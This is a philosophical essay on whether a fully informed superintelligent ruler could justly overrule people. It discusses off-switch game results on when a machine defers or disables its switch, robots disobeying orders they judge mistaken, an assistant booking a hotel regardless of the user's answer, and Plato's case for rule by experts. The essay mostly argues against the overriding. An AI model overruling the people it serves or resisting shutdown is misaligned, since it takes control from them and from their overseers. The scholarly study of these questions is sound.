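There is some evidence that people put a positive value on deciding. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, used an experiment to separate the value of having a decision right from the benefit of using it. The large majority of their subjects valued the right beyond that benefit. This shows that people want to decide, but doesn't quite show that their lives go better when they do. A ruler might think people overvalue control, just as it might think they overvalue winning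 a prize.

### When the machine only thinks it knows

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) takes up the same question for a longer relationship, in which a person gives a robot a series of orders. She knows what she cares about but sometimes orders the wrong thing. The robot uses her orders to work out what she cares about, then does whatever seems best for her, even if she has just ordered something else.

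If the robot's model of the person is right, its best policy never does worse on average than always obeying, and does better unless she is perfectly rational. As the robot learns from her, it obeys less and less, until it follows only the orders that are best for her anyway. The more mistakes she makes, the more it eventually gains by disobeying, although her mistakes also make her harder to learn from.

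The result can reverse if the robot's model leaves out something she cares about. In the simulations, each possible act had ten features that mattered to the person. Robots whose models included only some of these features disobeyed too often, because they mistook orders based on the missing features for errors. They could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Adding irrelevant features to a robot's model was much safer. That robot obeyed more than it needed to, but still did better than one that always obeyed.

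The job example works the same way. Suppose the machine is sure it knows whether the job would suit the woman, but it is wrong with probability $m$. Its decisions are worth $6 - 14m$, so they are better than hers only if $m$ is smaller than $e$. If it is wrong 20% of the time and she is wrong 10% of the time, its decisions are worth 3.2 and hers 4.6, but it will still overrule her because it is sure it is right.

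Milli and colleagues suggest a way for a robot to detect this. The kind of robot they recommend should nearly always agree with a person's first order, since it has little other evidence about her. It can therefore obey for a while and check how often it would have disagreed with a first order. If that happens often, its model is probably missing something and it should keep obeying. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience until then.

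The value of deciding for oneself could be one of the missing features. If a woman turned down a job that suited her because she wanted to find one herself, a robot that left this feature out might conclude that she didn't know what was good for her. A fully informed ruler wouldn't make this mistake, but a ruler might if it knew everything about happiness except the value of deciding for oneself.

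### Later versions of the game

Later work has mostly confirmed that deference depends on uncertainty. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) works out what the machine will do for any belief about $U$ and any pattern of human error. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the person's rationality is limited, the machine will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain.

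Even uncertainty about what people want may not be enough to make a better-informed ruler let them choose. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) uses an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which an assistant called Rob can book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking is worth 10 on average, and letting her decide is worth 18. If the range is −10 to 90 instead, Rob is 90% sure that she would like the hotel. Booking is then worth 40 on average, and letting her decide is worth 40.5. The difference is so small that Rob would book without asking if he thought there was more than about a 1.2% chance that her answer would be misleading.

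At 2%, Rob would still lose nothing by asking Alice's opinion, but it would book the hotel whatever she said. Neth points out that wanting to learn what somebody thinks is different from letting her decide. A ruler could similarly hold referendums and study the results without being bound by them.

The original game assumes that the person knows everything the machine knows, which is unlikely if the machine is a superintelligence. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In one of its examples, an assistant has some code that might delete a person's unwanted files. The assistant knows whether the code is for the old or the new version of her operating system, but only she knows which version she has. New code crashes the old system, while old code just fails to work on the new one. If the assistant always asks before running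 the code, the best average result is worth 1. If it asks only about new code and runs old code without asking, the average rises to 1.75. The gain comes from running old code on the old system, which she would have refused if asked because the code might have been new and crashed her computer. So it can be best for a machine not to ask, even when the person is perfectly rational and knows something it doesn't.

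They also prove that the machine never needs to defer if it knows everything relevant that the person knows. But a perfectly rational person can make every decision, with no loss, if the machine can tell her everything it has observed. As at Mill's bridge, superior knowledge gives a ruler a reason to overrule someone only if that person can't take it all in, or would still choose badly after hearing it. In the job example, $e$ should be the chance that she chooses wrongly after the machine has explained everything it can.

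### Rights that goods cannot compensate

A designer who wants a machine to defer to a person even when it knows more could make it value following the person's instructions for their own sake. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats a command to shut down as an emergency stop, whose value doesn't depend on the task the machine is helping with. Utilities are non-Archimedean when no amount of a lesser good adds up to a greater one.

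Two 2026 papers do something similar for welfare economics. In *Post-AGI Economies: Autonomy and the First Fundamental Theorem of Welfare Economics*, Perrier (2026) writes a person's welfare as $W(x, r, s)$, where $x$ is her goods, $r$ her autonomy rights and $s$ the institutions around her. Autonomy affects welfare partly because satisfying a preference someone else induced is not as good as satisfying one's own, and partly because people value having real options. Some of the rights in $r$ can have a price, and those behave much like $v$, in that enough of something else can make up for losing them.

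*Post-AGI Economies: Superposition and the Second Fundamental Theorem of Welfare Economics* (Perrier 2026) adds rights that don't work this way. A right is "non-fungible" if, after it changes, no adjustment to the person's goods would leave her exactly as well off as before. The second fundamental theorem holds that, under certain conditions, a government can reach any efficient outcome by redistributing wealth and leaving the rest to markets. Perrier proves that this fails when the outcome depends on a non-fungible right. Money can't replace such a right, so someone has to assign or protect it directly.

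If the woman's right to choose her own job were non-fungible in this sense, no salary could make up for losing it, and neither could the 1.4 that the informed machine would gain by choosing for her. She would keep the right however much the machine knew. But the proof assumes that such a right exists. Whether the woman has one depends on her own preferences, which a fully informed ruler would know. If an extra thousand pounds a month would exactly make up for letting somebody else choose her job, her right is fungible. Bartling and colleagues set out to measure how much people value decision rights, which makes sense only if that value is finite, at least for the kinds of decision one can study in an experiment.

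Treating the right as part of welfare also means the ruler can sometimes justify overriding it. If Mill's man steps onto the bridge and dies, he loses every choice he would have made afterwards. A ruler trying to maximize his autonomy might pull him back for that reason, however little it cared about his happiness. To forbid this, the right has to limit what the ruler may do to him, rather than being just another good for the ruler to maximize.

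## Whether happiness is the right thing to know about

The woman with the job offer may gain something by deciding for herself, and a ruler that wanted to treat her well would have to know how much. Facts about her feelings may not settle this, because it depends on what makes a life good for the person living it. The fully informed ruler knows, by stipulation, what would make people happy. That is enough if a good life is simply a happy one, but if it isn't, the ruler could foresee everybody's feelings perfectly and still run their lives badly.

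### Three theories of well-being

In 1984, Derek Parfit divided theories of well-being into three kinds. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* describes this division as standard, though it proposes a more expansive one.

According to hedonism, a life is good for someone to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. Jeremy Bentham thought a pleasure's value depended on its intensity and duration. A ruler that agreed with him would need to forecast people's feelings and then arrange whatever produced the best balance. This might have strange results. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, a soul waiting to be born must choose between eighty years as a human and a life of faint pleasure as an oyster, which can last as long as the soul likes. On Bentham's view, the oyster's life is better if it is long enough.

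On desire theories, a life is good for someone to the extent that she gets what she wants. It isn't enough for her to believe that she has got it. The ruler would therefore need to know people's desires as well as their feelings. If it simply counted satisfied desires, it would have a reason to create desires that were easy to satisfy. Parfit imagined a free and plentiful drug that gives no pleasure but leaves its users with a strong desire for more every morning. Each dose satisfies a desire, but few people would think the drug improves anyone's life.

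Some desire theorists therefore ask what people would want if they knew the facts. Suppose an orphan who grew up in a monastery can stay on as a monk or work outside as a cook or a gardener. He has no idea what the other lives are like, so he stays. A ruler might know that he would love gardening. But on a desire theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, gardening doesn't benefit him until he wants to do it. So the ruler would first have to show him what gardening is like.

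According to objective list theories, some things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. The ruler would need to know what is on the list and how much each item counts, which it couldn't learn by measuring people's feelings. Philosophers have only their own considered judgment to rely on. A superintelligence might judge better than they do, but knowing what makes people happy doesn't guarantee that it would.

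The three theories can lead to different advice about the same person. In an example made famous by John Rawls, a brilliant mathematician knows all her options and wants above all to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. A hedonistic ruler would ask whether she enjoyed it, and a ruler with a desire theory would leave her to it. A ruler with an objective list would probably think she was wasting her life but still might not stop her, because a theory of what is good for people doesn't by itself justify forcing it on them.

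### Which theory the Inquisitor needs

The Inquisitor offers people bread, songs and a quiet conscience. On hedonism, that could be a good life. But by his own account people also want to follow Christ and go to heaven, and he thinks they will find nothing after death. On a desire theory, the desires that matter most to them go unsatisfied, even though they never find out. On an objective-list theory that includes knowledge and autonomy, they lack those goods too.

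He could reply that people who understood the burdens of freedom would no longer want it. That may be true, but he hasn't told his subjects enough for their present wishes to count as informed. He could also draw up an objective list that gives most of the weight to peace and contentment, but that would be close to hedonism again. Either way, his defence is much easier if what people don't know can't make their lives worse. Theories that imply this are called mental-state theories, and hedonism is the best known.

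The philosopher Shelly Kagan gave a counterexample in which a businessman is happy because he thinks his family loves him and his colleagues respect him, but they are all deceiving him for their own gain. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, the common intuition is that his life is worse than that of a man who has the same experiences and isn't deceived. The Inquisitor's subjects eat real bread and have real families, but they are deceived about who governs them and what happens when they die.

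### The experience machine

Robert Nozick devised the most famous test of mental-state theories in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined a machine that could give people any experience they liked, such as writing a great novel, while they floated in a tank. In his 1989 version, people enter the machine for the rest of their lives and forget having done so. Friendly beings from another galaxy supply the machines, and everyone can use one, so nobody has to stay outside to look after others.

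Applied to hedonism, the argument has five steps:

1. If hedonism is true, the life with the better balance of pleasure over pain is better for the person who lives it.
2. Life in the machine would have a better balance than life outside.
3. So if hedonism is true, plugging in would be better for her.
4. Plugging in would not be better for her.
5. So hedonism is false.

Hedonists can hardly deny the first step, and Nozick stipulates the second. The fourth rests on people's reluctance to plug in. Nozick thought we want to do things and be a certain kind of person, as well as have the experiences. But people could want contact with reality without being better off for having it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore treats the argument as an inference to the best explanation: most people refuse the machine, and the best explanation is that contact with reality is good for them in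 itself. The argument weakens if something else better explains their refusal.

### What people choose

One rival explanation is status quo bias, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested it in 2010 by reversing the choice. In his story, as The Chronicle of Higher Education retells it, a man comes to your door, explains that your whole life has been a computer program, and asks whether you would like him to unplug you. De Brigard gave students three different accounts of life outside the program.

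| What the students learned about their real life | Chose to unplug |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 54% |
| They were in a maximum-security prison | 13% |
| They were multimillionaire artists in Monaco | 50% |

The often-quoted 13% shows only that few students would give up a pleasant illusion for prison. The Monaco result is more surprising, because half the students turned down a life that was both real and luxurious. De Brigard concluded that they valued the life they already had, whether or not it was real. But each group had only about 24 students, so the gap between 54% and 50% is a single student. His version also makes the machine the status quo, which could bias people in its favour.

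In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) tried to remove the bias in both directions. When he gave students Nozick's own scenario, 66 out of 79 preferred reality. Another group advised a stranger who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half outside it, and who had had nearly all his most enjoyable experiences in the machine. Of this group, 54.5% said the machine would be best for him.

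Weijers made the changes between these two scenarios one at a time. His talk *There's No Place Like Home* (2019) reports that removing irrelevant worries, such as the machine breaking down, raised the share choosing the machine by 16 percentage points. Asking about a stranger added 12 points, and splitting the stranger's past between the machine and reality added another 12. Only the last change deals directly with the status quo, although people may also be less attached to a stranger's present life than to their own. So status quo bias probably explains some, but not all, of the resistance to Nozick's machine.

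Boris's life in the machine would also be far more enjoyable than his life outside, so people could think that reality matters and still advise him to plug in. In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, Rowland (2017) made the two lives equally happy, and 73 out of 81 people then chose reality. The survey had no option for saying the lives were equally good, but Rowland also asked for explanations, and only one of the 73 wrote that it made no difference.

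These results are consistent if most people think reality has some value and many think enough pleasure can outweigh it. In that case hedonism is false, but a fully informed ruler might still put many people in machines. The ruler would need to know how much pleasure makes up for a given loss of reality, and whether that amount varies from person to person.

Much of what people want from reality may be contact with other people. In a later survey by Weijers, 42% of 140 people said they should accept a permanent place in a machine, even though they would meet only simulated people there. Among another 101 people, who imagined that all their family and friends had already entered machines of their own, 68% said they should accept. A ruler could therefore persuade many of the people who refused by first putting their family and friends in machines.

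A superintelligence might not need an experience machine to make people happy. When the philosophers Hindriks and Douven replaced the machine with a pill that improves people's experiences without cutting them off from the world, the share in favour rose from 29% to 53%. De Brigard (2025) adds in *Reality Doesn't Matter* that people already find meaning in virtual worlds such as Second Life. But these surveys record only what people would choose or what they think is best for somebody, and people could be wrong about what is good for a person, just as they are often wrong about their own future feelings.

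### Does a person have to endorse what is good for her?

Even if the ruler had the correct list of goods, imposing them might not improve people's lives. Ronald Dworkin, a legal philosopher (not the Gerald Dworkin who defined paternalism), argued that nothing makes a person's life better in itself unless she endorses it. *From Subjectivism and Pure Objectivism to Conditional Objectivism* (2026) retells his example of a misanthrope whom other people love deeply but who thinks their love is worthless. In Dworkin's view, their love doesn't make the misanthrope's life better.

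Dworkin contrasts his view with an "additive" view, on which love improves the misanthrope's life even if he doesn't value it, and would improve it more if he did. On the additive view, a ruler can benefit an atheist by making him pray, if prayer is good. On Dworkin's view, the ruler can't benefit him this way, however sure it is that prayer is good. It could still benefit him by making him wear a seat belt, because he already wants to stay alive.

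Arneson, who defends hard paternalism, replies with the example of Samantha, who writes an excellent poem but thinks it worthless because she has accepted a silly theory of art. He thinks the poem still makes her life better, and that her bad reasons for dismissing it can't cancel its value. I expect most people would agree. But Samantha chose to write the poem. Her case suggests that people can benefit from goods they don't endorse, but it doesn't show that they benefit from goods a ruler imposes on them.

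People also change their minds. A girl may hate her compulsory piano lessons at ten, be grateful for them at thirty and think them a waste of time at fifty. A fully informed ruler would foresee all three opinions, but Dworkin's rule doesn't specify which one counts. Wilkinson (2003), in *Against Dworkin's Endorsement Constraint*, argues that no interpretation of the rule handles such changes sensibly. *Liberalism and Paternalism* (2009) objects instead that many convictions are fairly unreflective and that the law helps to shape them. If so, a ruler could manage much of ordinary life without forcing anyone to act against a deep conviction.

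The 2026 paper on Arneson suggests the weaker rule that something on the objective list benefits a person unless she would rationally reject it after reflection. This deals with Samantha, who hasn't reflected. But it also gives the ruler much more freedom than Dworkin's rule, which requires the person to endorse the good herself. The ruler would only have to predict that she wouldn't reject it, and could do that without speaking to her.

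### Goods that people have to achieve for themselves

A ruler could give someone the answers to a crossword, but then she wouldn't have solved it herself. More knowledge or power wouldn't change that. If some of the goods in life are like this, the ruler can provide the conditions for them but not the goods themselves.

Mill thought that choosing one's way of life was partly like this. In *On Liberty*, he compares the mental and moral powers to muscles, which improve only with use. A ruler could deal with that by setting people exercises. But Mill also grants that someone might be guided along a good path without using his judgment, and asks what his "comparative worth as a human being" would then be. This goes further, because Mill thinks the man lacks something even on a good path. What he lacks may not be part of his own well-being, though, since a person can be less admirable without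 being worse off.

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz argues that autonomy is part of a good life, at least for people in modern societies. He says autonomy requires adequate mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation. He gives the example of a man who has fallen into a pit and will spend the rest of his life there. The man has enough to eat and can decide when to sleep or whether to scratch his ear. These are real choices, but they don't give him an autonomous life. The Inquisitor's subjects have more choices than this man, but the Inquisitor decides who may marry and have children, and leaves them to choose among songs and games.

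Raz thinks autonomy is valuable when people use it to pursue something good, so a ruler could remove a worthless option without much loss if plenty of good ones remained. The ruler would have much less excuse for choosing among the good ones on people's behalf.

### Experiences that change what a person values

L. A. Paul, in *Transformative Experience* (2014), discusses decisions that a person can't make by imagining how each outcome would suit her. Paul's main example is having a first child. A woman who has never been a parent doesn't know what it will be like for her, and the experience may change what she cares about. A fully informed ruler could know what it would be like for her, but the change in her values is a harder problem.

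Suppose these numbers describe how good each life would be by her values at the time:

| | By her present values | By the values she would have as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| She stays childless | 8 | 3 |
| She has a child | 5 | 9 |

Her present values favor staying childless, and if she does, she will still think she chose rightly. But if she has the child, she will be glad, because she will then have a parent's values, which favor having it. The ruler can know all four numbers and still not know which column to use. It can't just compare the 9 with the 8, because each measures how well a life meets a different set of values.

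A hedonistic ruler avoids this difficulty because it can add up the pleasure in each life, whatever the person values. A ruler with an objective list can compare the lives by that list. Paul's problem therefore mainly affects theories on which a person's own values determine what is good for her. Many people find these theories attractive because they seem to leave the person in charge.

Paul suggests that a person facing such a decision should ask whether she wants to discover who she will become. The ruler might predict her answer, but if she hasn't formed a wish either way, there may be nothing to predict, as with the woman who was patient about money on some days and impatient on others.

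### A ruler that leaves room for choice

If Dworkin, Mill, Raz and Paul are all right, a fully informed ruler would know this and rule accordingly. It would offer people good things and wait for them to see why they are good. It would leave them a wide choice of careers, partners and religions, and it wouldn't decide for anyone whether to have a first child. It would usually share the useful information it had. Life under this ruler might look much like life in a liberal country where people get unusually good advice.

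This reply largely succeeds. But if choosing for oneself is only one good among others, as Arneson thinks, the ruler can still be justified in overruling people whenever they would gain more than they lose.

*From Subjectivism and Pure Objectivism to Conditional Objectivism* argues that Arneson can't treat autonomy as just another good, because he defines it as pursuing goals that one has adopted after reflection, which makes a person's own attitude part of the good. That is true, but friendship also involves the friends' attitudes, and other goods can still outweigh it. So even if autonomy depends on a person's judgment, her judgment need not override every other good.

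If Dworkin's rule is right, forcing a good on someone who never comes to endorse it has no value in itself, so the ruler has no such value to weigh against the harm of coercion. But the ruler could still force people to avoid things they agree are bad for them.

Raz's third condition, independence, may be harder for the ruler to meet. If people lack independence whenever somebody else can withdraw their options, leaving them alone isn't enough, and the ruler would have to give up some of its power. It would do so if independence were worth more to people than the protection that power could give them, such as protection from war.

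### Asking a better-informed version of the person

A ruler that wants to know what is good for the woman, by her own standards, might try to work out what she would want if she knew as much as it does. Peter Railton developed this idea in *Moral Realism* (1986). He describes Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and wants milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse. "Lonnie-Plus", Lonnie with full information and no errors of reasoning, would want him to drink clear fluids instead. For Railton, what is good for a person is what their better-informed self would want them to want.

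Lonnie-Plus doesn't need clear fluids himself, so the question is what he would want for Lonnie in Lonnie's position. Railton also thought that a person's good must be something he could care about, at least if he were rational and informed. An account of his good that could never engage him would alienate him from it.

This works well for milk, but Connie Rosati, in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), doubts that it works for whole lives. To know what life as a nun or a gambler would be like for her, the woman would have to experience each one with the feelings and concerns that go with it. Nobody can have all of these at once. If she lived the lives one after another, the earlier ones would affect how she experienced the later ones. If she forgot each life before starting the next, she would still have to compare them at the end from some particular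 point of view.

Rosati also asks why the woman should accept the verdict. Somebody who has absorbed that much experience may have a very different personality, and might regard the woman's present concerns as an adult regards a child's. The woman could reasonably wonder whether such a person is still an authority on what is good for her. A superintelligence could easily store all the information, but this second objection would remain. It would also have to choose the order in which the simulated woman learned things, and different orders might produce advisers who disagreed.

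Even if they all agreed, they would only be advisers. Lonnie-Plus wants Lonnie to want clear fluids, but he may not want anybody to force Lonnie to drink them. An informed version of the woman might say that the job abroad would suit her, but that she should still be free to turn it down.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed something similar for all of humanity in 2004. He wanted a superintelligence to pursue humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition" so that its goal wouldn't simply preserve its programmers' opinions. This volition is roughly what we would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. In a simple case, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Handing him box B gives him what he would have asked for if he had known.

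The proposal has a safeguard that Railton's lacks. The AI is supposed to act on our extrapolated wishes where they agree, and to extrapolate them in the way we would wish. If informed people wanted to run their own lives, a correct extrapolation would include that. But our wishes about how to extrapolate may be confused, and if the AI has to improve them first, it needs a method for that. Somebody has to choose the first method, and the choice could affect the result.

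Zhou (2026) argues in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude* that nobody "has a coherent extrapolated volition that can be outsourced", because each person and each group is a coalition of competing wills. In Zhou's view, conflict among these wills is often productive, and ending it for good would make some of them lose permanently.

Zhou could be right about people without refuting Yudkowsky's proposal. If our wishes never agreed, however far the AI extrapolated them, it would have nothing to act on and should leave us alone. The danger is greater if the AI finds agreement only because it chose a method of extrapolation that removes the disagreements. A woman torn between adventure and staying near her parents might become completely certain if she thought about it for a thousand years, but that wouldn't mean the decision was already hers.

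### Who defines flourishing?

AI developers already face a smaller version of this problem. In *Positive Alignment* (2026), Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues argue that AI systems should actively help people flourish, as well as avoid harming them. The group includes researchers from Oxford, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They take flourishing to include health, life satisfaction, meaning, character and close relationships, which is closer to an objective list than to hedonism, and they accept that the mixture varies between people and cultures.

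Laukkonen and colleagues recognise that a system built to promote all this could become paternalistic, especially if it had hidden values and nudged everyone towards them. They argue that users and communities should decide the system's goals. One user might want an assistant that only follows instructions, while another might ask to be held to his long-term goals. They call the second arrangement "consented guidance" and contrast it with "technocratic imposition", in which someone else sets or enforces the goals.

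Guidance a user has asked for isn't paternalism on Gerald Dworkin's definition, since the user consents. If a user tells his assistant in January to nag him about drinking, nagging him in March overrules at most his own idea of a good life. The arrangement is less clear when users and communities disagree. A religious community might want its system to encourage marriage at twenty, while one of its members might not want to marry at all. The system would then guide her by somebody else's idea of flourishing unless her choice overrides the community's.

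The proposal also doesn't specify what the system should do about a user who has thought carefully and chosen his own goals, but got them wrong. Laukkonen and colleagues would let him keep those goals. A fully informed ruler might know that he would be better off with different goals, even after counting everything he gains by choosing for himself.

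## Whether knowing better gives a right to rule

If a fully informed ruler tells a man that he has chosen the wrong goals, he would be wise to believe it, but he may have no duty to do what it says. Expertise makes a person's advice worth believing, while practical authority lets a person give directives that others have a duty to follow. A retired doctor may know exactly what is wrong with a stranger on a train and still have no authority over her. Practical authority does not require expertise either, since a tax inspector may have it and know very little.

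### Plato's doctor

Plato thought that enough knowledge could turn an expert into a ruler. In the *Statesman*, a dialogue from the fourth century BC, a visitor from the Greek city of Elea tries to define the statesman with the help of a young man named Socrates (not the philosopher). The visitor treats ruling as a science and concludes that the only real government is one whose rulers have this science, whether or not they are rich, follow written laws, or have willing subjects. He expects very few people to qualify. Young Socrates agrees, saying that a city of a thousand men couldn't produce fifty first-rate draughts players, let alone fifty kings.

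The visitor argues mainly by comparing ruling with medicine. We call a man a doctor whether he treats us with our consent or against our will, and whether he cuts, burns or purges us, so long as he knows what he is doing and makes us healthier. In the same way, a ruler with knowledge may kill or banish some citizens if he acts justly and the city is better for it. Young Socrates accepts all of this and objects only when the visitor adds that such a ruler can do without laws.

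The visitor replies that laws are crude because they apply one rule to people who differ, as athletics trainers set the same exercises for a whole class. He compares the law to a stubborn, ignorant man who won't let anyone ask him a question. Lawmakers accept this crudeness because none of them could "sit beside each person all his life" and tell him what to do. He says a ruler who could do that would hardly restrict himself by writing laws. A superintelligence might be able to guide everyone individually at the same time.

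The visitor then asks about force. Suppose a doctor makes a patient take the right treatment, against the patient's wishes and against the textbook. The patient can make any complaint except that it was bad medicine. The visitor says injustice is the political equivalent of bad medicine, so people can't call it unjust when a ruler forces them to do something better and more just than what they did before.

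This last step doesn't work. Even if the medicine was good, the patient can complain that the doctor had no right to treat him, and that is a complaint of injustice. The visitor rules out this complaint because he has already assumed that injustice in politics is a lack of skill.

Under English law, a doctor's superior knowledge doesn't entitle her to treat an adult who is able to decide and refuses. In *Re C*, a case reported in 1994, a 68-year-old patient in a secure psychiatric hospital had a gangrenous foot. The surgeon gave him about a 15% chance of surviving without an amputation, but he refused it. The judge found that he understood the information well enough to decide, and forbade the hospital to amputate without his written consent. The patient survived, but the law would have protected his refusal even if he had been certain to die. A hard paternalist can say that the law is wrong,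 but he can't then appeal to our ordinary trust in doctors, because most people who trust their doctor don't think she may operate on them against their will whenever she is right.

### The ruler Plato was waiting for

Plato did not think anybody he knew of should have this kind of power. His *Laws*, a later dialogue, says that no law stands above knowledge, and that someone with a natural grasp of what is best would need no laws over him. It adds that such minds hardly exist. People with unaccountable power look after themselves, even if they know better, so cities have to settle for laws.

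The *Statesman* reaches the same conclusion through satire. The visitor imagines that people have lost patience with doctors and ships' captains, some of whom take bribes to kill their patients or abandon their passengers on shore. An assembly open to everyone votes on how to perform surgery and how to sail, and has the results carved on tablets. Officials chosen by lot then treat the sick according to the tablets, and face trial at the end of the year if they departed from them. Anyone who researches medicine or navigation risks execution for corrupting the young, which was one of the charges against the philosopher Socrates. Young Socrates says that life under these rules would be unbearable.

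Yet the visitor defends obedience to law in cities that have no true statesman, because an ignorant official who breaks the rules for money or as a favour will do even more harm than the rules do. Plato has him say that people live under laws because they don't believe anyone could be worthy of absolute power, and they expect a man who held it to hurt and kill whomever he likes. They would welcome a ruler with the right knowledge and character, he says, but no one in a city is plainly superior from birth, as the ruler of a beehive is.

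Plato's reasons for preferring laws all concern the rulers available to him, so they don't apply to a fully informed ruler. He also predicts that people would be glad to have such a ruler. If everyone were glad, the ruler would have nobody to force. The medical comparison is needed to justify ruling people who aren't glad, but it fails to do so.

### The age of Kronos

The *Statesman* also contains a myth about people who lived under such a ruler. In the age of the god Kronos, a god looked after human beings as a shepherd looks after sheep. They had no cities and no families, because they grew out of the earth, with no memory of earlier lives. Fruit grew without farming, and the weather was so mild that they slept naked on soft grass.

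Plato's visitor asks young Socrates whether those people were happier than we are. When the young man can't say, the visitor answers that it depends on how they used their leisure. If they used it for philosophy, and learned what they could from one another and from the animals (which could talk), they were immeasurably happier than people now. If they only ate, drank and told each other stories, he says the answer is just as easy, plainly meaning that they were worse off. He leaves the question open because nobody knows which they did.

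The Inquisitor's subjects, with their songs and games, would do badly on this test. But the test concerns how people spend their time, and a god could in principle arrange for them to do philosophy. Plato asks whether the herd lived well without questioning the god's right to tend it.

In the story, the god's care ended when he let go of the tiller and the world began to turn the other way. People were left among wild animals, and they had no skills because they had never needed any. They survived only because other gods gave them fire, crafts and seeds. This is a good reason to worry about depending on a ruler that might one day leave, but a ruler that would never leave, or that taught people to manage without it, would avoid the problem.

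In the myth told in Plato's *Laws*, Kronos put higher beings in charge of humans because he knew that no human could hold absolute power without becoming arrogant and unjust. The *Laws* compares this to how we treat animals, since we don't appoint an ox to govern oxen. This early argument for rule by a superior kind of mind assumes that the difference between the ruler and the ruled is what matters. But we herd oxen partly because they can't understand reasons, and people can, even if their ruler is much cleverer than they are. People also keep oxen mostly for human benefit, so the comparison is an odd way to defend a kind ruler.

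The visitor himself says that comparing the statesman to a shepherd was a mistake, because the comparison described a god, whereas human statesmen resemble their subjects in nature and upbringing. He adds that he should have distinguished the care that people accept from a true king from the care that a tyrant imposes. Shortly afterwards, however, when he compares rulers to doctors, he says that the subjects' willingness doesn't matter. The two passages are hard to reconcile, and a defender of the fully informed ruler can cite only the second.

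### From expert to boss

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund breaks the case for rule by the wise into three steps:

1. There are truths about what a government should do, which don't depend on how it decides.
2. Some people know these truths better than others do.
3. Those who know better should therefore have political authority over the rest.

Many defenders of democracy reject one of the first two steps, saying either that political questions have no right answers or that nobody is better than anyone else at finding them. Estlund thinks both replies are implausible, and they would be useless against a ruler we have stipulated to be right. He accepts the first two steps but rejects the third, because being correct doesn't make someone the boss. He calls the mistake of thinking it does the "expert/boss fallacy".

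Estlund's reason is that ruling other people by force is morally permissible only if there is a justification that all qualified points of view could accept. "Qualified" means something like "reasonable" and excludes crazy or vicious views, though he does not give an exact test.

Mill's proposal to give educated people extra votes illustrates the requirement. Graduates may well know more about economics than other voters. But they also come disproportionately from certain classes and backgrounds, and may share biases that nobody has yet identified. Those biases could do more harm than their education does good. A reasonable person could suspect this without being able to prove it, and she would then have no reason to accept the graduates' extra power over her, even if they would in fact govern well.

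Giving everyone one vote doesn't require ranking people by wisdom. Estlund thinks democracy does better than chance at finding the right answer, though he doesn't claim that it always finds it, or even that it does so more often than the wise would. He thinks democratic decisions have authority because democracy is the most reliable method among those that every qualified point of view could accept. He compares it with a jury trial, whose verdict has authority even when the jury has made an honest mistake.

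### A ruler whose reliability nobody disputes

Suppose a superintelligence has made correct forecasts about people's lives for fifty years, and no reasonable person doubts that it will continue to do so. Mill's graduates could never have such a record. It would then be unreasonable to suspect the superintelligence of hidden bias, and Estlund's objection to the graduates would not apply to it. To that extent, his argument depends on disagreement about who the experts are, which a machine with a good enough record could end.

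People could agree about the machine's forecasts and still disagree about what a good life is. A hedonist and a Catholic nun might both trust it to predict how happy a novice would be if she left the convent, but only the hedonist would conclude that it knows what is best for her. To satisfy Estlund's requirement, the machine would have to justify its rule in a way both could accept, which would be difficult if it ruled on the basis of either one's view. It might be able to convince everybody of the correct theory, but if so, it could probably convince them of an incorrect one too, so their agreement would be weak evidence that they had seen the reasons for themselves.

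Someone could also accept that the machine knows what is good and still not want it in charge. Zhou writes that no single force can be trusted with authority over everyone and that "nobody owes allegiance to any force that claims to try". One of Zhou's reasons is that whoever seeks power puts their own interests first, which the fully informed ruler, by stipulation, does not do. But Zhou also thinks the only future worth building is one in which people perfect themselves instead of having all their problems solved for them, and better evidence that the ruler is reliable would not answer that objection.

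Whether the ruler passes Estlund's test therefore depends on whether views like Zhou's are qualified. If rejecting a reliable ruler is enough to make someone unreasonable, the requirement protects nobody, because it excludes everyone who objects. If every sincere objection is qualified, no government passes, since there are sincere anarchists. A sensible standard has to fall between these extremes. Under almost any such standard, a person who wants to choose her own religion seems reasonable, but a person who insists on choosing her plane's altitude does not. So the ruler might meet the requirement for air traffic control but fail it for religion.

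### Raz's service conception

Joseph Raz's account of authority allows for this sort of division. He starts with two people who can't settle a dispute and ask an arbitrator to decide it. She should decide based on the reasons that apply to them, ignoring what would suit her. Once she has decided, they should do as she says and not reargue those reasons.

Raz thinks legitimate authority in general provides this kind of service. In *The Morality of Freedom*, he says the normal way to show that one person has authority over another is to show that the second would probably better follow the reasons that already apply to him if he accepted the first's directives as binding than if he tried to follow those reasons directly. This can be true even if the second person hasn't consented.

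The subject is supposed to replace her own assessment with the directive, not just add it to her list of considerations. This can sound servile, but it often leads her to make more right decisions. Suppose an adviser makes 100 recommendations, of which 95 are right, and the subject follows all but ten that she has a hunch are wrong. If nine of those ten were right, and her own choice was right only in the tenth case, she makes 87 right decisions instead of the 95 she would have made by following every recommendation.

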